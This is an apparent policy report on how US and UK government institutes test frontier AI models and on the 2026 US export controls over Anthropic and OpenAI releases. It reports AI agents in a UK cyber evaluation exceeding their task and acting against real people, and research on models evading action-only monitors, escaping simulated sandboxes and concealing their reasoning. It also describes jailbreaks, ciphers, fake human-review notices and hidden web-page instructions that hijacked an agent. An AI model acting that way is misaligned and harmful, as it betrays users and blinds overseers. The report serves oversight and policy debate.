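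The institutes concentrate on abilities that matter to national security, such as breaking into computers, helping to make biological or chemical weapons, and acting for long periods without human direction. They test knowledge by asking questions with known answers, and hacking by giving the model a simulated company network to attack and counting the steps it completes. They also "red-team" the safeguards, which means attacking them as an adversary would. The most valuable find is a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around a model's safety rules.

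### Who learns the results

Testers report their findings to the company first. In the 2025 work with Anthropic, they reported problems as they found them, engineers made repairs, and the testers then attacked the repaired version. CAISI also shares its work inside the government through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts. When the group started in November 2024, its members included the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

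The public learns much less. Companies usually summarize outside tests in the document they publish with a new model, and they choose what to include. CAISI used to publish some reports of its own but has reportedly been ordered to stop (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had ended. The White House has also withheld key documents about its testing framework from a nonprofit that sued for them, according to The Information.

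CSET, the Georgetown research center that Helen Toner heads, notes that the government may want to keep a new capability secret while officials prepare a response. A detailed report on a jailbreak would also help people exploit it before the company fixed it. But CSET sees strong reasons to publish even fairly sensitive findings, because outsiders cannot respond to capabilities they do not know about and foreign governments may assume the worst. Neither argument for secrecy supports a general halt to publication, since an institute can report that an attack succeeded without describing the method.

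Testers who find something alarming just before a launch cannot stop the release. They can warn the company, which may fix the problem, delay the model or release it anyway. They can also warn officials elsewhere in government who have stronger powers. The Next Web points out that CAISI has no authority to subpoena documents or delay a release, and that a company could legally decline to submit a model it knew to be dangerous.

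### CAISI

CAISI began under President Biden in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and shifted its focus to standards and national security. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but it made all its current testing agreements under the name CAISI. Its job is to be the industry's main point of contact with the US government for testing, joint research and best practices on commercial AI.

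The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, gave the institute access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released.

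The May agreements allow testing in classified environments and let evaluators from other agencies take part. The agreements are not contracts, and a company can withdraw at any time. The Next Web links the expansion to Anthropic's Mythos, which showed officials what they might miss if a company outside the program built something similar. It also suggests that the new members wanted to show cooperation before the government compelled it. The Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the new members may have felt less free to refuse than the term "voluntary" implies.

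CAISI is small for this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, calls it "tiny" and puts its budget at $10 million a year. The Next Web reported fewer than 200 staff, but the number CAISI itself employs is probably far lower, because $10 million would provide only $50,000 each for 200 people, before any spending on computers.

CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the White House pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the post. Few people who have never worked for a frontier AI company can judge a frontier model, and his removal gives the next candidate a reason to stay in industry. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI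 Director*). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has been acting director since then.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders would find it hard to notice softened findings without published reports.

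### UK AISI

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology whose mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It describes itself as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security. The Associated Press comparison with CAISI implies that its budget is about $80 million a year.

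UK AISI tests models before and after release and works with the National Cyber Security Centre and defense scientists, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on research into more than 30 frontier systems. Companies cooperate with the institute under understandings rather than legislation. The British government signed broad memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025.

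| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Home | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Founded | 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute | November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute |
| Annual budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Voluntary cooperation with developers |
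| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Public reports in late 2026 | Stopped | Continuing |

Britain has little leverage over American companies, so it mainly offers them skilled testing. That has been enough to get UK AISI deep access, but a company that stopped finding the tests useful would lose little by ending them.

### What companies changed after tests

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described problems the institutes had found and how the companies had responded. One concerned ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI studied an early version and attacked the released product. It found two security flaws that OpenAI's engineers at first thought no one could exploit because of other protections. CAISI's testers then combined the flaws with a "hijacking" attack, in which hidden text on a web page gives an agent new instructions.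 About half the time, this let them control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites where that person had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

UK AISI worked with OpenAI on preventing the use of its models to help make biological weapons. Testing began in May 2025 and covered both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and the company responded by fixing software, changing how it enforced its rules and training its filters further. In GPT-5, several jailbreaks defeated the model's refusals but set off a separate monitor. One jailbreak got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI was still fixing it when it published its safety report on the model.

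Anthropic asked both institutes to attack the filters protecting its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. Some attacks hid harmful requests in ciphers. Others inserted false notices that a human had already reviewed the conversation. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised a harmful exchange from the filters. In response, Anthropic restructured its safeguards, because patching that one method would have left similar attacks open.

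The companies wrote these accounts themselves and had an interest in choosing cases that ended well. The accounts show that the institutes found serious problems the companies had missed, but not how often a company rejected a finding or released a model before fixing it. UK AISI's broader results are mixed. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But a few hours of work would not deter a determined group, and the testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested.

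Tests of raw ability lead less directly to repairs. A company could conclude from a high score in the joint cyber test of July 2026 that a model needed stronger protection or a narrower release, but the score did not reveal a specific flaw that engineers could fix.

### The accident at UK AISI

Capability tests now carry risks of their own. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that in a small number of runs of one of its cyber evaluations, AI agents had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. The agents used internet access that the testers had given them to match the tools a real attacker would have.

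The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made with help from the National Cyber Security Centre: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how it designs them. By October 1, AISI could resume most of its work.

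The tighter limits could make the test understate the danger, because an agent without the internet may do worse than a real attacker's agent would. A small institute also has to spend part of its budget on containing the models it tests. Several AI companies had similar accidents in 2026, which suggests that the problem came less from British carelessness than from how capable the models had become.

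### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers read this text for signs that a model is planning something it should not. A monitor, often another AI model, can do the same during ordinary use and block an action before it causes harm. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

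*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to map how this kind of evidence could deteriorate. UK AISI then tracked it in pre-release tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2, 2026) reported that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

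The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. Recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute says that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

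The escape test measured what models can do when told to, so it does not show that they choose to hide plans from their testers. But it does make a reassuring test result less informative. If a model refused to help with an attack and its written reasoning looked harmless, a tester used to have fairly good grounds for thinking the refusal was genuine. A model that can control what it writes might behave well only because it has recognized the test, or might perform below its real ability, without revealing either in its written reasoning.

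Testers will need other evidence, such as longer trials, comparisons with earlier versions of the same model and measurements of its internal activity. Most of this requires more access than a tester gets by sending prompts to a finished model, so the institutes are becoming more dependent on the companies. The trend also weakens one of UK AISI's new precautions, live monitoring of dangerous tests, because the monitor must be able to recognize what the agent is doing.

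### What only governments can add

Private testing firms can do much of the work described so far, but they cannot lawfully obtain the secrets needed to judge some of a model's answers. In the United States, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment anyone creates it. An AI company without the right clearances could ask its model how to build a nuclear bomb, but could not lawfully check the answer against a real design.

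The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret environment in 2024. It then wrote a list of warning signs that separate dangerous conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or history, and kept the list's secrecy level low enough to share it with Anthropic. The company used the list to generate several hundred artificial conversations and built a filter to sort them. In tests, the filter caught about 95% of the dangerous conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic began using it on Claude in 2025.

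The government thus shared the benefit of its knowledge without revealing the designs. The 95% figure is less certain than it looks, because real users do not write like artificial test cases. News about the Middle East later caused the filter to flag some innocent conversations, so Anthropic had to add a check that considered the wider context.

CSET describes similar work on chemical and biological risks under a 2024 agreement between the Commerce and Energy Departments, in which CAISI and the national laboratories test models against classified data. CSET also recommends that intelligence agencies share what they know about foreign attempts to steal models. Companies would find most of this help hard to buy elsewhere, so they have a reason to cooperate even without goodwill or fear.

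The NNSA was also one of the agencies that issued stop-work orders when the government broke with Anthropic in early 2026. The orders concerned the NNSA's use of Anthropic's products, but they show how a contract dispute can put safety work at risk when the same agency both buys a company's models and tests them.

### Does voluntary access make companies more candid?

Critics say that a system without legal force works only as long as companies choose to cooperate. This objection applies mainly to closed models before release, because anyone can test a model once its developer publishes the weights. CAISI evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. After the weights are published, however,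 the developer can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

Time is a more serious limit, even when the company cooperates. If a model does something dangerous in one of every thousand tasks, testers who run 300 tasks have a 74% chance of never seeing it. Once released to millions of users, the model could do it many times on the first day. The June 2026 executive order helps by providing for up to 30 days of government access to some models, but more days do not make up for too few testers. OpenAI's work with UK AISI suggests a better approach, because it continued across two products and did not depend on one launch date.

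Starting tests early also matters because some risks now emerge during development, according to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). A company can use an unfinished model in its own research for months, and a test just before launch would miss anything that went wrong in that period.

Defenders of the voluntary approach argue that companies will tell a partner things they would hide from a regulator. A law has to list what a company must submit, and a company that fears a fine will have its lawyers submit nothing more. Anthropic, for example, would probably not volunteer a record of its safeguards' known weaknesses to a body that could use it to block a product. UK AISI favors the voluntary approach and says it does not seek to "mandate requirements" for developers. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support,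 which is consistent with the case for voluntary testing, although a company might also favor a friendly tester to avoid a stricter one.

The 2025 tests support the claim about candor, but they do not show that legal powers would destroy it. Aviation has long combined candor with enforcement. American pilots report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, while the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft and suspend licenses. Pilots are candid because the agency that receives their reports is separate from the enforcing agency and cannot punish them.

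CAISI shares a department with the officials who impose export controls, and its task force has included the Pentagon. Companies are therefore somewhat less candid with it, as they would be with a regulator, even though it lacks a regulator's power to stop a dangerous release. UK AISI is better placed because it has published most of its major findings and has no comparable dispute with the companies it tests.

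Congress or Parliament could make testing mandatory without losing this cooperation. A law could require a test before release and require the testers to confirm that they had the time and access they asked for. The testers would share their findings only with the company unless they found a severe danger, in which case a separate regulator could step in. Lawmakers would have to define that exception narrowly, because a company that expected every bad result to reach the regulator would again have a reason not to cooperate fully.

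## How the United States came to control model releases in 2026

CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, cannot stop a company from releasing a model. On June 12, 2026, however, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, three days after their launch, and the company switched both off for everyone that night. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to about twenty approved companies. No statute required either company to get permission for a release, and an executive order President Trump signed on June 2 disclaimed any such requirement.

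### The Mythos announcement

Officials' alarm goes back to April 7, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It wanted them to fix their own systems before attackers got a similar model.

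Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, compared Mythos Preview with Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6. In one experiment, the models tried to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete attack by morning. The last result may matter most for policy, because a shortage of skilled attackers had been one of the main limits on serious hacking.

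Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work. The ability came with general gains in coding and reasoning, so other developers were likely to develop the same ability soon, and any rule about dangerous hacking models would apply to the best general-purpose models.

Over the next two months Anthropic widened access, consulting the government about whom to include. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that officials approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad. They cite a Washington Post story saying that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls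 before the June launch, which suggests that a single product flaw was not the only reason for the later order.

### Executive Order 14409

With the order of June 2, the administration tried to set up a regular process. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had planned to sign on May 21. He rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

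Much of the order concerns defense against hacking. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their own systems, and the Treasury was to form a clearinghouse where government and industry would find software flaws, confirm them and coordinate repairs. Section 3 covers the release of models. The table lists its main clauses and the order's relevant general provisions, taken from the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

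| Clause | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 3, opening | The Treasury, the NSA and the Homeland Security Department's cyber agency lead the work and have 60 days | Which of them prevails if they disagree |
| 3(a) | A classified test of models' hacking abilities; the NSA's director decides which are "covered frontier models" | The threshold, and how much developers will learn about it |
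| 3(b)(i) | Developers can ask whether a model they are still building is covered | How quickly the government must answer |
| 3(b)(ii) | Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners" | How long the partners have the model before the public does |
| 3(b)(iii) | Government and developer work together to choose the trusted partners | How they choose |
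| 3(c) | Nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models | Whether some other law does |
| 5(a) | Agencies keep the legal powers they already have | |
| 5(c) | No one can enforce the order against the government in court | |

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners. Press accounts often describe them incorrectly as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last, so a developer that gave the government the full 30 days and then spent another 30 with partners would reach ordinary customers after 60 days and would still have followed the process.

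The NSA's director decides which models to cover. The agency knows more about hacking than any civilian office, but it uses these models for its own work and so has an interest in getting them early. It also belongs to the Pentagon, which was in court with Anthropic at the time. CAISI had the testing agreements and the experience, but it takes part only through its parent agency, which the leading departments must consult.

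A White House official later described the order as barring any mandatory licensing, but clause 3(c) only prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licensing system. Clause 5(a) preserves their power to restrict a model under another law. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" and notes how much government machinery it creates. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick used a power that it had left in place.

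### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 went on general sale with filters against hacking requests. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic goes further and says it had explicit approval (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026).

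Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's filters. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported the problem to Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call on another subject, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to two people familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a different account from Politico, in which the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every laboratory's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reports.

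Anthropic and the administration give different accounts of June 12. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Officials say they had already spent hours asking the company to act. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. The models were still available when Lutnick's letter arrived shortly after 5 p.m.

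Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed an individual license before it exported either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). He warned of criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. Under American export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a French engineer in Paris or Chicago, as well as Anthropic's own staff who were neither citizens nor permanent residents.

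Americans could still lawfully use Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Because even one forbidden user could have put it in breach, Anthropic had cut off everyone by 10 p.m.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used an export rule to take the model away from Americans too. An official's earlier statement gives that reading some support. The official had said that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, an aim that has little to do with users' nationality.

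### Was the bypass dangerous?

Sacks said that the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account, in which Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave older and weaker models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

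Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* describes an open letter dated June 14 in which more than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls.

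Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon obtained nothing special, but weaker evidence about the filters, because a method that gets routine help with one program might get more harmful help with another. Anthropic replies that it had set the filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the bypass got past only that margin. But Anthropic and the government took about two weeks to review the report. On June 12, officials had a warning from a major investor in Anthropic, who had little to gain from a false alarm, while Anthropic itself was confident that nothing was wrong.

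Officials may also have had a second worry. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that they feared someone in China had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear who had done so or how the White House knew. Anthropic said the White House never raised this with the company.

These facts would justify asking for a short pause while CAISI checked the bypass, but they do not explain why Anthropic got so little information or time. Officials also reportedly wanted guardrails that no one could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible for any current model. That standard would have required the government to withdraw every competing product as well.

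### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a license because an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once and needs no public notice. Officials had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

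The military-intelligence rule applies to a list of countries, but Lutnick restricted access for nearly every foreigner, including citizens of allied states. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked him about this in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Among other things, they also asked what facts supported the finding of a military-intelligence risk, and whether the department had followed the process, including public notice, that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology.

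It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the model's weights. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

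The government could reply that a rival can copy a model by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a close parallel in existing rules. With enough work, a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the finished software, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. If that possibility does not make sharing finished software a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a chatbot's answers one.

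Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic. He thinks some answers might be controlled technology, for instance if they contained the information needed to build equipment or software for cyberattacks. That theory would support a rule against giving such answers to foreigners, but it would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters were failing, so the legal question again depends on the disputed bypass. Rozenshtein still considers the legal framework more plausible than the one behind the Pentagon's designation. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

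Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, but Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the government has the power to impose them. Other developers therefore have to plan as if it does.

### The terms of return

Access returned in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the controls still applied to everyone else and that nothing changed for Fable 5. A letter of June 30, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the license requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 returned to a set of US organizations,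 and Anthropic was still discussing wider access with the government.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. The filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the earlier and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI's experts did hold this view of the earlier safeguards, it weakens the case for the order.

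The company also promised to give the government earlier access to any future model that advances abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around it. It will report serious bypasses of those safeguards quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. Lutnick treated at least part of this as a commitment to him, writing in a June 26 letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic made these promises while its best products were under a government ban, although the June 2 order had presented early access as a company's free choice.

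### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launch and knew it might have to release the model in stages. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the number to around twenty. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) traces the government's request for a staggered release to concerns at two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy. The administration reportedly thought a slow release would let intelligence agencies spot threats before hostile users had the model. It was unclear how officials chose the customers.

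OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 fell short of the company's highest danger level. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, found flaws in two browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete attack without help. Sol was, however, competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark. An administration official had told Axios two weeks earlier that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, and GPT-5.6 probably came close enough to that level for the requirement to apply.

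OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and said that it should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against hacking. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also described its participation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Late on July 7, the company announced that it would release all three versions to the public on July 9.

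Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) first described this as a green light from the government. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". But the week before, Lutnick had said that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

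| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's instrument | Export-control letter | Export-control letter | Request |
| Stage at which it came | After public launch | After launch to selected partners | Before public launch |
| Access under the restriction | No one, in practice | No one at first; listed organizations from June 26 | About 20 approved companies at first |
| Threat for ignoring it | Criminal and civil penalties | Criminal and civil penalties | None stated |
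| End of the restriction | License requirement lifted June 30 | License requirement lifted June 30; wider access still under discussion | Public release July 9 |

### The framework of August 2026

The administration finished its voluntary framework around the order's 60-day deadline. On August 3, a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was finished and said companies would attend a meeting about it the next day, but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

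More than two months later, the framework's text was still unpublished, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had been allowed to see it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The UK AI Security Institute also tests American models before release. If companies may not show a covered model to foreign officials until the US government has finished testing it, the institute would get less time with the model before release, or no early access at all.

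Whether the framework covers a model matters most for open-weight models. The executive order does not mention them, and its sequence of government access, trusted partners and then wider release suits a model that stays on the developer's servers. Leaving open-weight models out would create a large gap in the framework. If they were included, the decision made before publication would be nearly final, since no one can recall the copies. The framework also gives the government no control over Chinese developers, although the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could do everything that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do.

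The government has good reason to keep part of the framework secret. The tests are classified, and publishing the questions would show adversaries what worries the NSA and let developers train their models to pass. Without revealing the tests, however, the government could publish who makes the decision, how long it may take, what a developer can do if it disagrees, and how officials choose trusted partners.

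### Is it licensing?

How voluntary a system is depends largely on what happens to companies that refuse. Anthropic did not take down its models when officials asked on June 12, and within hours it faced an order backed by criminal penalties. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted limits it openly disliked. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime", because "companies will not screw with the White House". On this view, a formal license would add little because developers already expect the government to act against a release it opposes.

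The White House is right that no general permit exists. Officials had to find a legal power for their one binding order, and a customer was able to challenge it in court. The order lasted 18 days. OpenAI's limits lasted 13 days and ended with a public launch. An agency that issues licenses, by contrast, can usually withhold one until the company shows that it qualifies.

The administration also had a real danger to deal with. A model that lets an untrained person produce a working attack overnight could do great damage if its filters failed, and more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unrepaired when Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic had held the model back for this reason. Officials told Axios they "never wanted this to happen" and described the export controls as a last resort. The restrictions on OpenAI, which had good relations with the White House, suggest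 that the concern about hacking was genuine and that Anthropic was not the only target.

A real danger explains why a government would want control over releases, but it does not make that control voluntary. By late 2026, the American system worked like licensing for a company about to launch a model with strong hacking abilities, even though its force came mainly from one example and the expectation that officials would repeat it. A court ruling against the Commerce Department's legal theory, or an administration less willing to use it, could end the system quickly. A licensing statute would last longer and give developers written rules.

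### Criteria, favoritism and the advantage of size

The government has not published its criteria for intervening. The House members asked Lutnick whether other models had the same abilities as Fable 5 and whether his department had tested them all against one standard. Without an answer, a developer cannot tell before launch whether a minor bypass will lead to a phone call or a ban. Anthropic has begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how hard it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first of these. The scale would also help officials, although the companies writing it have an interest in setting a high bar for intervention.

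Unwritten rules also leave room for favoritism. Several of the officials' complaints to Axios were about Anthropic's manner. One source said that the company and the administration "speak in different languages", and another suggested that a change of attitude might settle the matter if there was no technical fix. The administration also faulted Anthropic for turning to a security expert whom officials saw as a "radical Democrat". Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

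The White House says the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the order. The government's treatment of OpenAI partly supports this, but it made a request of OpenAI and held talks for a month, while it gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Fable 5 was already on sale. No one outside government can tell how much of the rest was political, and a published standard would have made that easier to judge.

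Officials can also favor companies less visibly, through their control over the lists of partners. A company that gets a model weeks before its competitors can repair its software first, and may also build products first. The order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, but Mythos Preview's launch partners were mostly very large technology companies. In October, Anthropic made part of its own selection more open by announcing three tiers of access to its strongest cyber tools, for which qualifying security professionals can apply.

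Large developers can also bear the process more easily. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100 chip to run automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards. Anthropic doubled the staff working on Fable 5's safeguards and is setting up a team to watch for reported bypasses around the clock. Both companies could send senior engineers to Washington at short notice. A smaller developer whose model crossed the NSA's threshold might have to give up the launch. Few small firms can train such a model now, but because the threshold is based on ability, more of their models will cross it as training methods improve.

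The episode may also have made companies less willing to report problems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage laboratories from being open with the government about their models. Amazon's researchers acted responsibly by telling the developer. After Amazon's chief executive also told the government, employees joked that the company had "snitched", and a product in which Amazon had a large financial interest became unavailable for more than two weeks, so the next company in that position may tell only the developer.

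Anthropic objected more to how the government used its power than to the power itself. In an essay published earlier that month, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". After the order, the company called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Rozenshtein similarly argues, from a legal perspective, that Congress will have to set the standards and the process if Washington intends to allow or block frontier models for national security reasons.

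## Regulation by statute and by independent auditors

Congress has passed no law on the release of frontier models, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department had to interpret an export statute broadly to cover them. The European Union and three American states do have laws on frontier AI. An EU regulator can order a company to withdraw a model. The state laws mostly require companies to publish safety plans and follow them, but the California and New York laws omit any routine check that companies are following their plans.

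### What the EU requires

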